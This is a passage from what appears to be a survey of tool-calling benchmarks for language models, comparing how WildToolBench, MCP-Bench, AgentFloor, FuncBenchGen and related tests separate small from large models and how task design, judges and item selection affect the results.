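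The ten models' scores differ more on the later parts of BFCL, with a range of 23 points on the Live requests, 41 on conversations and 44 on search and memory. But the ranking is strange. GPT-5 comes last on the Live requests and second to last on conversations, but second on search and memory and first on τ²-bench by 31 points. Gemini-2.5-Pro scores 25% on conversations, below the roughly 30% that Sassella and colleagues measured for the 4B and 8B Qwen models.

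The set-up probably explains why Gemini-2.5-Pro, Google's flagship model of 2025, scored below a 4B model on conversations. Xu, Deng and colleagues measured it at 76.8% on the Live requests, almost 13 points above the figure here. So a wide spread of scores doesn't by itself show that BFCL's conversations measure ability well.

### Users who leave things unsaid

Yu and colleagues also built a benchmark of their own, WildToolBench. They argue that real users rarely give an assistant very hard tasks. The difficulty comes from the way people talk, and the benchmark includes three examples of it:

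- Users combine several simple wishes in one message, so the model has to work out which calls depend on others.
- They leave out information that came up earlier. After asking about the weather in Beijing, a user may just say "How about Shanghai?"
- They switch between giving tasks, asking follow-up questions and chatting, so the model has to keep deciding whether to make a call at all.

The team studied logs of real conversations, wrote scenarios that resemble them, and matched them with tools from a collection of about 1,600 public APIs. Language models played the user and the assistant to produce first drafts. Human experts then chose and rewrote the user's messages, because the drafts were too tidy, and corrected the tool calls. Over four rounds of checking, the share of sound data rose from 62% to 94%, and the team continued until it found no more errors. The work took nine experts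 a month.

The result is 256 conversations with four tasks each. A quarter of the 1,024 tasks need one call, a quarter need several, a quarter require the model to ask the user a question, and the rest need no call. For tasks with several calls, experts marked which calls depend on others, and a program computed every valid order. The harness compares the model's calls with these orders and stops at the first call that fits none of them. A conversation counts as correct only if the model gets all four tasks right.

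Yu and colleagues tested 57 models. The table shows the accuracy of ten of them.

| Model | One call | Several calls | Ask the user | No call | All tasks | Whole conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 23.8 | 4.7 | 15.2 | 82.0 | 31.4 | 0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 48.8 | 18.4 | 20.7 | 73.8 | 40.4 | 4.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.7 | 25.4 | 28.9 | 73.0 | 45.0 | 4.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 59.0 | 32.0 | 34.4 | 82.8 | 52.1 | 6.3 |
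| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 60.2 | 28.9 | 38.7 | 87.9 | 53.9 | 7.8 |
| ToolACE2-8B | 62.1 | 37.9 | 34.0 | 84.4 | 54.6 | 7.4 |
| GPT-5 | 46.1 | 34.4 | 31.6 | 84.4 | 49.1 | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 60.2 | 41.8 | 39.5 | 78.1 | 54.9 | 11.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2 | 43.8 | 41.8 | 80.5 | 56.5 | 12.5 |
| Gemini-2.0-Thinking | 56.6 | 40.2 | 52.3 | 94.9 | 61.0 | 14.5 |

On tasks that need one call, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 each got 154 of 256 right. A ceiling effect can't explain the tie, because all three failed 40% of the tasks. On tasks with several calls, the 4B model trailed GPT-4o by 13 points and Claude Sonnet 4 by 15, and both gaps are more than three standard errors by the unpaired formula. This is the clearest evidence among these benchmarks that tasks with several calls can separate a small model from large ones it matches on single calls.

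This difference barely shows in the overall score, where the 4B model is only one point behind GPT-4o because it does better on tasks that need no call. A model can score well on those tasks by not making calls. Hammer2.1-1.5B, a specialised small model, got the highest score on them, 96.1%, but got fewer than 5% of the one-call tasks right.

Even on tasks with several calls, a small model with the right training can score about as well as a large one. ToolACE2-8B, which was trained for tool calling, trails GPT-4o by 4 points, less than one standard error. On the hardest tasks, which mix parallel and dependent calls, its 20.2% is practically the same as GPT-4o's 21.4%. It is less efficient, though. Of the tasks that allow parallel calls, it completed only 22% in the fewest possible rounds, compared with 41% for GPT-4o. Most other specialised models did worse than ToolACE2-8B, and Yu and colleagues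 conclude that such training generalises poorly, but ToolACE2-8B is an exception.

Within the Qwen2.5 family, the 72B model leads the 3B model by 10 points on single calls and by 14 points on multiple calls. The 32B model scores 38.7% on multiple calls, higher than the 72B model, so size doesn't fully explain those scores either.

Yu and colleagues emphasise that no model got more than 15% of the conversations right. The scores are low partly because a model must succeed on all four tasks in a conversation. GPT-4o succeeded on 73% of first tasks, 55% of second tasks and 46% of third and fourth tasks. If these successes were independent, it would complete about 8% of conversations; it completed 11.7%. Differences between models are hard to see when scores are this close to zero. GPT-4o completed 30 conversations and Qwen3-4B-Thinking completed 20, a gap of 1.5 standard errors. The most publicised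 number from WildToolBench therefore separates these two models less reliably than the column for several calls.

Some of the results seem to come from faults in the set-up. Llama-3.3-70B got 9 of the 256 single-call tasks right and none of the multi-call tasks, although in Caldeira's test it chose the right function from a list of ten in 91% of cases. GPT-5 is 14 points behind the 4B model on single-call tasks. Unnecessary calls make up 32% of GPT-5's errors, the highest share among the 16 models in the main comparison with published error profiles. A harness that stops at the first unexpected call can't distinguish a confused model from one that makes a harmless extra check.

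### Live tools and long plans

*MCP-Bench* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) connected models to 28 live servers with 250 tools. Each server is a program that offers tools through MCP, and the tools on one server are meant to work together. In one medical task, the user asks why melanoma patients with a certain mutation become resistant to treatment, and wants influential recent papers, clinical trials that are recruiting, and reports of serious side effects, all with sources.

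OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the 104 tasks. It looked for chains of tools in which each tool's output can be the next one's input, then wrote a task for each chain. After automatic checks on whether the tasks were solvable and useful, o4-mini rewrote them in vaguer language that left out the tool names and the steps, and people inspected the results. Every task also includes ten irrelevant servers, which add more than 100 tools. A model has up to 20 rounds and can make several tool calls in each.

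Simple rules check whether the model's calls name real tools, follow the required format and run without errors. o4-mini then judges how well the model completed the task, used its tools and planned its work. The table shows some scores for seven of the 20 models. The first two columns are percentages, and the others run from 0 to 1.

| Model | Real tool names | Correct format | Suitable tools | Respect for dependencies | Overall |
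|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.1 | 89.4 | 0.352 | 0.221 | 0.428 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 99.2 | 90.5 | 0.523 | 0.287 | 0.510 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.5 | 98.1 | 0.555 | 0.352 | 0.557 |
| GPT-4o | 98.9 | 98.3 | 0.627 | 0.405 | 0.595 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 98.8 | 99.1 | 0.661 | 0.509 | 0.654 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 0.689 | 0.541 | 0.681 |
| GPT-5 | 100.0 | 99.3 | 0.767 | 0.649 | 0.749 |

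Llama-3.1-8B scores within 4 points of GPT-5 on tool names, but the judge's scores differ much more. GPT-5 scores more than twice as high as the 8B model for choosing suitable tools and almost three times as high for respecting dependencies, which means calling tools in an order that makes the necessary inputs available.

The near-tie on tool names understates how many errors the 8B model makes, because it averages about 156 calls per task, compared with 79 for GPT-5 and 22 for GPT-4o. At its error rates, a typical task includes about 6 calls to tools that don't exist and another 16 in the wrong format.

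The overall score understates the difference between the models. It is the average of four parts, one of which is the rule-based checks that nearly every model passes. Without that part, Llama-3.1-8B would score 0.26 and GPT-5 0.67, and the gap would grow from 0.32 to 0.40.

The judged efficiency score, which partly reflects whether a model makes independent calls in parallel, does not separate models well, even when their overall scores are very different. GPT-5 gets 0.339, Claude Sonnet 4 0.328 and GPT-OSS-20B 0.309, all far below the maximum.

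Tasks that need several servers, which were meant to be harder, barely widen the gap between the smallest and the strongest model. Llama-3.1-8B's score falls from 0.438 on single-server tasks to 0.415 on multi-server tasks, while GPT-5's stays at 0.75. The larger Llama-3.3-70B falls much further, from 0.590 to 0.520. The 8B model may have fallen less because its score was already low.

MCP-Bench clearly separates Llama-3.1-8B from GPT-5, but Llama-3.1-8B dates from 2024 and is the only model in the comparison with a published size below 10 billion parameters. Llama-3.1-70B, from the same release, scores 0.08 higher. The newer GPT-OSS-20B, with only about 3.6 billion active parameters, beats both Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o. A newer small model might come much closer to the top than Llama-3.1-8B did.

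### What realism costs

Real workflows come with only one solution each. The gold answer in ShortcutsBench is the sequence of actions that a particular user built, so a model that reaches the same result in another way loses marks. Shen and colleagues couldn't easily check results instead, because many actions, such as opening a folder, return nothing, and others produce PDFs or formatted text that is hard to show to a language model.

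Live services avoid that problem but change over time. If one model is tested in August and another in December, they may get different search results, or a server may have closed in between. An apparent difference between the models could then come from the test dates. *MCPAgentBench* (2025) criticises existing benchmarks for depending on remote servers and runs 141 servers locally instead. This makes comparisons between models fairer but the tests somewhat less realistic.

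*LiveMCPBench* (Mo, 2025) supplies a ready-made set of 70 servers with 527 tools. A language model judges the outcome because some of the data still changes and many tasks have several valid solutions. The judge can accept a correct solution that no gold answer includes, but Vaghasiya and colleagues found that its verdicts on this benchmark can be wrong and its scores unstable.

Wang and colleagues tried to make their judge more consistent by shuffling the order of the criteria five times and averaging the scores. In a 2025 version of their paper, since revised, they had three people rate the judge's decisions from 0 (disagree) to 2 (fully agree). The average rating rose from 1.24 to 1.43 with this method, so a fair amount of disagreement remained. The OpenAI model used as the judge also wrote the tasks, and the three highest scores went to OpenAI models. Those models may well have been the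 best, but a second judge from another company would help to rule out a bias toward familiar answers.

Simulated users are another source of error. In τ-bench and τ²-bench, a language model plays the customer. Yu and colleagues object that such customers are unrealistically flawless, which makes the tasks too easy, and that they make results unstable. But τ²-bench's telecom tasks aren't too easy for every model, since the scores Yu and colleagues collected range from 24.6% to 96.7%. The same ten models' scores for whole conversations in WildToolBench range only from 5.9% to 14.1%. WildToolBench avoids simulated users by fixing the user's messages in advance, but this means the model gets no answer if it asks a sensible question that the benchmark's writers didn't expect.

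Realistic tasks also take a lot of work to produce, so benchmarks usually have few of them. Nine experts spent a month on WildToolBench's 1,024 tasks. MCPAgentBench has 178 tasks, MCP-Bench 104 and LiveMCPBench 95. On a pass-or-fail test with 100 tasks, two models that each succeed about half the time must score 14 points apart for the gap to be statistically significant by the unpaired formula. MCP-Bench gives partial credit, so it may need a smaller gap. Running the models costs money too. Shen and colleagues spent $592 to test Gemini-1.5-Pro on only 801 of their requests.

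### Which tests are filling up again

GPT-5 scored 96.7% on the telecom part of τ²-bench in 2025, which leaves almost no room to show that a newer model is better. The telecom tasks could still separate weaker models from GPT-5, since GPT-4o and GLM-4.5 scored only about 25%.

Version 4 of BFCL leaves models more room to improve. In LLM Stats' *BFCL-V4*, a ranking of eight models, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 with 397 billion parameters leads at 72.9%, and the version with 27 billion scores 68.5%. Neither is a small model, but the larger one has almost 15 times as many parameters and is only 4.4 points ahead on a score that gives 70% of its weight to conversations, web search and memory. Scores within this family may be converging well below the maximum.

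Strong models score near the maximum on MCP-Bench's checks of tool names and call formats, so those checks now barely help rank them. Judged planning scores are still well below the maximum, as are scores on WildToolBench, where even the best model failed more than half of the tasks that need several calls. But these results come from models from 2025 and earlier, and the strongest models have improved a great deal since then.

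## Benchmarks with controlled levels of difficulty

Realistic tasks are hard for several reasons at once. If a small model fails a WildToolBench task that needs several calls, the cause may be the number of calls, a detail the user left out, or the choice of tools. A benchmark builder can instead control the difficulty by changing one or two features of the task at a time, and report a separate score for each level. If the levels run from very easy to very hard, two models that differ in ability should score differently on at least one of them.

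### Easy, medium and hard questions

*CallNavi, A Challenge and Empirical Study on LLM Function Calling and Routing* (Song, Tang and colleagues, 2025) presents an early benchmark of this kind, with 729 questions about ten types of business, such as banking and aviation. The 456 easy questions each need one function call. The 188 medium ones need several calls, but the question supplies every argument. In the 85 hard ones, some arguments come from earlier calls, for instance when a model has to look up a package's ID before it can ask where the package is. The prompt lists every function for the question's type of business, up to about 100.

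The table shows how often some of the 18 models named exactly the right functions, as percentages.

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 84.2 | 62.2 | 40.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 91.6 | 81.3 | 55.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 94.5 | 83.5 | 47.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.1 | 93.0 | 56.4 |
| GPT-4o | 97.8 | 91.4 | 61.1 |

The levels differ in difficulty, since Llama-3.1-70B's score falls from 94.5% to 47.0% across them. They separate the 3B model from GPT-4o by 14 points on easy questions, 29 on medium ones and 21 on hard ones. But they don't separate the 8B Llama from the 70B one. The 8B model trails by 3 points on easy questions and leads by 8 on hard ones, and that lead is only seven questions, or about one standard error.

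The results for whole calls are harder to interpret. GPT-4o got 80% of the easy calls completely right, while no general-purpose open model reached 30%. But when Song and colleagues let Gemma2-27B choose the functions first and fill in the arguments in a second step, its score on the easy questions rose from 22% to 60%. Much of its deficit therefore came from having to do both at once. Prompting also changes how hard a level is. Telling GPT-4o to work backwards from the final call raised its score for choosing functions on the hard questions from 61% to 89%.

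### Six tiers of tool use

Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *AgentFloor*, divide difficulty more finely. Their benchmark has 30 tasks in six tiers, with five tasks in each:

- **No tool:** follow an instruction without calling anything.
- **One call:** use a single tool.
- **Two-call chain:** pass the output of the first tool to the second.
- **Branching:** decide what to do next from an intermediate result.
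- **Synthesis:** combine several sources and recover when they conflict.
- **Long planning:** keep to a set of constraints over many steps.

Every task offers the same eight tools, which search, look up and compare records, list options, check constraints, calculate values and submit a decision. They use a small simulated database, so the environment stays the same between runs. A model has one step in the lowest tier and up to ten in the highest. To pass, it must give the right answer, use the required sequence of tools, submit a valid decision where the task calls for one, and avoid forbidden behaviour such as inventing a tool.

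Karmakar and Chatterjee tested GPT-5 and 16 open models with 0.27 to 32 billion parameters. Each open model attempted every task 25 times, five times under each of five wordings, and GPT-5 attempted most tasks nine times. Including some side experiments, there were 16,542 runs. The table shows the percentage of runs that each of eight models passed.

| Model | No tool | One call | Two-call chain | Branching | Synthesis | Long planning |
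|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 80 | 44 | 39 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| Ministral-3 3B | 72 | 88 | 56 | 16 | 20 | 4 |
| Nemotron-3 Nano 4B | 92 | 76 | 72 | 20 | 36 | 0 |
| Ministral-3 8B | 75 | 84 | 84 | 56 | 16 | 16 |
| Ministral-3 14B | 49 | 24 | 28 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Gemma4 26B | 100 | 96 | 72 | 59 | 32 | 0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 76 | 96 | 72 | 36 | 9 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 80 | 98 | 82 | 51 | 42 | 10 |

The benchmark separates GPT-5 from Mistral's Ministral-3 3B most clearly in its middle tiers. GPT-5 scores 10 points higher on single calls, 26 on two-call chains, 35 on branching, 22 on synthesis and 6 on long planning. Item response theory predicts this pattern, because tasks in the middle tiers are hard for the small model but within the large model's ability.

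A benchmark with only the single-call tier would make the 3B model look nearly as good as GPT-5, and so would one with only long planning. When both models score low, the floor effect hides differences between them just as a ceiling effect does, though the low scores can easily be mistaken for evidence of a demanding test.

The tier that best separates two models also depends on which models are compared. Ministral-3 3B and 8B differ most on branching, by 40 points. The 8B model matches GPT-5 on two-call chains and branching but trails it by 26 points on synthesis. Qwen3 0.6B and 32B differ most on single calls, where the smallest models still struggle.

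Some results have little to do with model size. Ministral-3 14B passes 24% of the single-call runs, compared with 84% for Ministral-3 8B, and Karmakar and Chatterjee can't explain why. They suspect a faulty tool template in Mistral Small 3.2, a 24B model that passes 93% of single-call runs but only 16% of two-call chains. A similar fault could explain the 14B model's scores. The harness counts only calls in a model's built-in format, so a format mismatch would look like a lack of ability.

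### The tie between Gemma4 26B and GPT-5

AgentFloor's main result is that Gemma4 26B and GPT-5 performed about equally well, passing 60.0% and 59.6% of their runs across all six tiers. Karmakar and Chatterjee set a 10-point equivalence margin before the analysis, and the 90% interval for the gap, from −4.0 to 5.1 points, falls within it. They also calculate that each passed task costs about one-fifteenth as much with Gemma4 26B on a Mac as with GPT-5, and conclude that companies should reserve the strongest models for long planning.

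The two models tie overall, but not in every tier. The table compares their matched runs, and a positive difference favours Gemma4 26B.

| Tier | Gemma4 26B | GPT-5 | Difference in passes | 95% interval in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 45 of 45 | 36 of 45 | +9 | 9 to 33 |
| One call | 45 of 45 | 44 of 45 | +1 | 0 to 7 |
| Two-call chain | 33 of 45 | 37 of 45 | −4 | −24 to 7 |
| Branching | 24 of 45 | 23 of 45 | +1 | −13 to 18 |
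| Synthesis | 18 of 45 | 19 of 45 | −1 | −20 to 16 |
| Long planning | 0 of 49 | 5 of 49 | −5 | −18 to −2 |

Gemma4 26B has one more pass than GPT-5 overall. It has nine more in the only tier that involves no tools and eight fewer across the five tiers that do. Without the no-tool tier, it trails GPT-5 by about 3.5 points.

All nine of GPT-5's failures in the no-tool tier come from one task, summarising an incident. A keyword matcher checks the summary for the required elements, and it didn't recognise the technical vocabulary GPT-5 used to paraphrase the source. Karmakar and Chatterjee deny that the harness is at fault, because Gemma4 26B passed the task every time and Granite4 3B, a small IBM model, passed it 84% of the time. But the 84% probably isn't for this task. It is also Granite's score for the whole tier, and the interval they quote with it, 78% to 90%, is about right for the tier's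 125 runs but far too narrow for one task's 25 runs. Even if smaller models do pass, a keyword matcher favours summaries that copy words from the source, so their success doesn't show that GPT-5's summaries were bad.

Removing the tier would not overturn the formal result. Judging from the published intervals, the 90% interval for the remaining tiers would be roughly −8 to 1 points, which fits within a 10-point margin but not a 5-point one.

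The small number of tasks is a more serious weakness. The 270 comparisons come from only 30 tasks, each repeated nine times, and the intervals appear to be calculated as if the repeats were independent. GPT-5's nine identical failures show that they are not. In the extreme case where all nine runs of each task agree, the standard error would be three times as large, about 8 points, and the interval would no longer fit inside the margin.

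The results for single tiers are even weaker. On two-call chains, branching and synthesis, the intervals are 31 to 36 points wide, so they are consistent with either a practical tie or a large gap in either direction. Karmakar and Chatterjee therefore do not claim equivalence on those tiers.

The tie is also imperfect evidence about small and large models, because Gemma4 26B is too big to count as small here and GPT-5, which dates from August 2025, is no longer among the strongest models. For small models, the evidence covers only the easiest tasks. In a separate comparison with a correction for multiple tests, Nemotron-3 Nano 4B and Qwen3 8B were no more than 10 points worse than GPT-5 on the no-tool tier. None of the 16 open models passed that test on any tier above single calls.

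### Two models near zero

Gemma4 26B passed none of its long-planning runs and GPT-5 passed about a tenth, but the two models failed in different ways. Gemma4 26B ran out of steps in 41% of its runs and called tools that didn't exist in 36%. GPT-5 never called a nonexistent tool. In 39% of its runs it made some successful calls and then stopped before finishing, and in another 24% it planned the work but hardly started it.

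Small changes to the set-up helped on one of the five planning tasks, which involves buying a bundle of items. Ministral-3 8B had worked through the task correctly but had given its answer as text instead of calling the tool that submits a decision. An explicit instruction to call that tool raised its score from 0% to 100%. The same instruction did not help four other models, including GPT-5, which had not reached an answer to submit. When Karmakar and Chatterjee doubled the number of steps, GPT-5 passed four runs out of nine, up from one.

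A score near zero can therefore come from a model that can't plan, one that omits the final step, or one that needs more time. With only five tasks in the tier, missing a single instruction can lower a model's score by 20 percentage points.

### Tasks generated from a hidden graph

AgentFloor's tasks are fixed, so its builders can't easily add levels when models improve. *Towards Reliable Benchmarking* (Maekawa, Hassell et al., 2025) introduces FuncBenchGen, a program that generates new tasks at any chosen level of difficulty. It creates the functions at test time, so no model can have seen them in training.

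Each task is a graph in which the nodes are functions and an arrow means that one function needs the output of another. The model sees the functions but not the graph. It must work out which calls lead to the value the user wants, and in what order. The tester chooses four numbers:

- how many functions the solution requires, which Maekawa and colleagues call core nodes;
- the depth, which is the number of arrows in the longest chain;
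- how many distractors can take the output of a core function but lead nowhere useful;
- how many distractors have no connection to the solution.

Here is a small example with four core functions, a depth of two and one distractor of each kind:

```
Known: p = 731, q = 204          Wanted: the output of func_tol

p --> func_yep --> func_rud --> func_tol --> answer
q --> func_ayj ---------------> func_tol
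      func_yep --> func_bix                 (connected distractor)
                   func_gek                 (unconnected distractor)
```

A correct solution takes four calls:

```
func_yep(731)      returns 118
func_ayj(204)      returns 562
func_rud(118)      returns 907
func_tol(907, 562) returns 345     <- the answer
```

The function names are random, so the model can't use them to infer what the functions do. Each description states only the function's input and output types, which also have random labels. The model has to notice, for example, that `func_rud` accepts the type that `func_yep` returns. If it passes 118 to `func_tol` instead of 562, the function returns a random wrong number without an error message. The harness stops the model once it has made twice the necessary number of calls.

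Maekawa and colleagues tested seven models on tasks with 5, 10 and 20 core functions, up to 40 distractors and a range of depths. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model solved.

| Model | 5 functions | 10 functions | 20 functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 72.5 | 38.2 | 15.0 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 46.5 | 14.4 | 6.0 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 31.5 | 13.8 | 7.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0 | 7.6 | 4.2 |
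| GPT-4.1 | 12.0 | 2.2 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0 | 8.2 | 3.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 11.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Here the floor effect appears gradually, and the test gets worse at telling these models apart as it gets harder. GPT-5 leads GPT-5-mini by 56 points with 5 functions, 31 with 10 and 11 with 20. Gemini-2.5-Pro's lead over GPT-5-mini shrinks from 30 points, about seven standard errors, to less than 2 points, which could easily be chance.

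For the weakest models, even the easiest level in the table is too hard. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini score 12% and 11% with 5 functions, so this level gives little evidence of whether the larger model is better. FuncBenchGen could generate easier tasks for these models, such as shallower ones. GPT-5 solved nearly 90% of the 10-function tasks at a depth of one, but fewer than 30% at depths of four to eight.

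Distractors that connect to the solution lowered every model's score, but GPT-5 did slightly better with unconnected distractors than with none. A tester who wants increasing levels of difficulty therefore has to check that each setting makes the task harder for the models being tested.

Most errors came from losing track of values. At least two-thirds of each model's faulty calls used a value that the model hadn't yet obtained. The models almost never called functions that didn't exist. When Maekawa and colleagues changed the functions to repeat all the values found so far, GPT-5's success rate on one group of 5-function tasks rose from 62.5% to 81.3%. A company could add the same reminder to its own tools, which would reduce the advantage of a model that remembers values without help.

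FuncBenchGen shows how to match a test's difficulty to the models being tested, but it hasn't yet compared small and large models. Of the seven models it tested, only Qwen3 has a published size, 235 billion parameters.

### Reporting a length instead of a percentage

A percentage at a fixed level always runs into a ceiling or a floor eventually. An alternative is to increase the length of the task until the model fails half the time, and report that length. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, call it the horizon length. Solving the earlier formula for independent steps, P(success) = pⁿ, for n gives the number of steps H after which the success rate falls to s:

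```
H = ln(s) / ln(p)
```

If every step must be right and errors are independent, a model that gets 95% of steps right has less than a 50% chance of completing a 14-step task. A model that gets 98% right reaches that point at 35 steps, so a 3-point difference in per-step accuracy lets it handle tasks about 2.5 times as long at the same success rate.

Sinha and colleagues tested Qwen3 models from 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 models from 4 to 27 billion on a simple task. The prompt contains a dictionary that gives each word a number. On every turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The task requires no planning and no knowledge beyond the prompt. All but the two 4B models were nearly perfect on the first turn, so a single-turn test would have shown little difference among the rest. Over many turns, the larger models stayed accurate considerably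 longer, although even Qwen3-32B fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns.

The formula is only a guide, because accuracy on each step fell as the task went on. Sinha and colleagues planted errors in the earlier turns and found that models then made more errors of their own. Models that reason before answering did not show this effect, and they could handle far more steps in a single turn. GPT-5 completed more than 2,100 and Claude Sonnet 4 completed 432. By the formula, the two models would score about 97% and 85% on a 100-step test, and Claude would score close to 0% on a 5,000-step test.

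Adding numbers is very different from booking a flight, but a tool-use benchmark with adjustable task length could report its results in the same way.

### Whether artificial tasks predict real work

Controlling difficulty in this way makes the tasks look less like anything a user would ask for. Maekawa and colleagues argue that real requests still have the same structure. For example, a user might want a sightseeing tour near the hotel and a taxi an hour after it ends. The assistant has to find the hotel, search for tours nearby, pick an available one and then book the taxi, and each step after the first depends on an earlier one. *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, also recommends treating long tool-use tasks as dependency graphs.

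FuncBenchGen removes clues that a real assistant has. A function name like `search_tours` suggests what the function does, and many real services return an error message when they receive a bad value. A model that relies on such clues may do much better in real use than on FuncBenchGen's randomly named functions. The benchmark's graphs also leave out difficulties of real work, such as vague requests and users who change their minds. Karmakar and Chatterjee similarly caution that AgentFloor doesn't measure performance with live services.

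This objection can be tested. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* suggests that developers of a new benchmark run it on some of the models in the paper's public dataset, then check whether the ranking agrees with those from other benchmarks meant to measure the same ability. Neither AgentFloor nor FuncBenchGen includes such a check. The realistic benchmarks don't all agree either. GPT-5 ranks first on FuncBenchGen and on MCP-Bench's live tools but scores below a 4B model on WildToolBench.

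*Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed existing benchmarks and found that only 53.4% came with a justification of why they validly measure their target.

Writing tasks by hand doesn't guarantee quality. A second paper by Koren, Bar-Haim and Goldsteen (2026), *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, used language models to judge whether the tasks in conversational benchmarks were consistent and covered the written policy. The hand-made airline tasks in τ³-bench, the corrected successor to τ²-bench, scored about as low as tasks generated by Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. Part of the reason is that τ³-bench describes the expected behaviour in less detail, so the scores may exaggerate the problem.

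A clear advantage of generated tasks is that the dependencies between steps can be made correct by construction. FuncBenchGen does this by drawing the dependency graph first and then writing functions to fit it. This is useful because, as *SynAE* (2026) points out, earlier checks of synthetic tool-calling tests rarely covered dependencies between steps.

### Choosing tasks because they separate models

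A builder who only wants a benchmark to discriminate between models could keep the tasks on which they differ and drop the rest. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) comes close to endorsing this, since it defines a benchmark's validity by how well its items discriminate among the strongest models. *SSP-Bench* (2026) treats validity and discrimination as separate requirements, and warns that a benchmark that discriminates between models but isn't valid "measures the wrong thing".

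Selecting tasks for how well they separate models risks keeping tasks that measure the wrong thing. On AgentFloor's summary task, Gemma4 26B passed all nine of its runs and GPT-5 passed none, which is the largest possible separation. This selection method would keep the task, though it mostly seems to measure whether a model repeats the source's vocabulary.

Selecting test items can also build in the result being tested. Qian and colleagues, working on general benchmarks, chose items partly because larger models in a family got them right more often than smaller ones. On the selected third of the items, Qwen3-32B's average score rose from 69.1% to 92.3%, while a 1.5B model's fell from 28.5% to 15.2%. They wanted a shorter test that ranks models as the full one does, and they largely succeeded. But the wider gap is very weak evidence that larger models are better, because the procedure penalised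 items on which the small models did well.

They did test three models that had played no part in selecting the items. The gap between the 32B and 7B versions grew from 17 points to 28, so the chosen items also separate models outside the original group. But these three were earlier versions of Qwen2.5 models that had taken part, so an unrelated family would be a fairer test.

Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, rank models from weakest to strongest and choose items by the point at which models begin to succeed. This improved a measure of discrimination by 17.9% on average over the best rival method, but they used Qwen3 models both to choose the items and to test the result. They also flag items on which stronger models do unexpectedly badly. The number flagged depends heavily on the choice of reference models. In GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they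 flagged 4% of items with one group of models and 28% with another. The flags are useful for finding faulty questions, and the team found content and scoring errors among the flagged items. But a flag alone is a poor reason to delete an item, since a small model may really be better at it.

Earlier work on filtering out easy items had discouraging results. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, took four language tests and removed the items that were easy for a chosen model, using 18 different models in turn as the filter. Stronger filters made the tests harder for nearly all models. On one test, where most models had scored between 80% and 90%, none scored above 45% after the strongest filter. But the ranking of the models changed with the filter, the filtering model's own score fell more than the others',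 and human annotators disagreed on an unusually large share of the remaining items.

A recent tool-use benchmark may have a related problem. *A Matter of TASTE* (Keren, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) generates harder versions of τ²-bench's three domains, with vaguer, less cooperative simulated users and decoys in the database, such as a fully booked flight on the right route. Gemini-3-Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both scored 72% on the original airline tasks, but 34% and 64% respectively on the new ones.

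Gemini models built the tasks, which complicates this apparent success for harder tasks. Gemini-3-Flash wrote the first drafts and Gemini-3-Pro made them harder. If the pattern that Phang and colleagues found carries over, this may have lowered Gemini-3-Flash's score more than its rivals' scores. However, a task could enter the benchmark only if Gemini-3-Flash had solved it with the help of hints, which might have favoured that model. The simulated user also affects scores. Gemini-3-Flash scored 56% on the same tasks when GPT-5.2 replaced Gemini-3-Flash as the customer, but Keren and colleagues didn't test Claude with GPT-5.2 as the customer. They did read all 15 tasks that no model solved and found every one valid, so broken tasks don't explain those failures.

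Setting difficulty by the structure of the task avoids most of this circularity. FuncBenchGen can rank a level with 20 functions as harder than one with 5 before any model is tested, and the results can then contradict that ranking. It can also keep levels on which models tie. Keeping only tasks that separate models would remove most of AgentFloor's single-call tasks, where Gemma4 26B and GPT-5 almost never fail, and a company looking for a cheaper model to handle single calls would lose the results it most needs.
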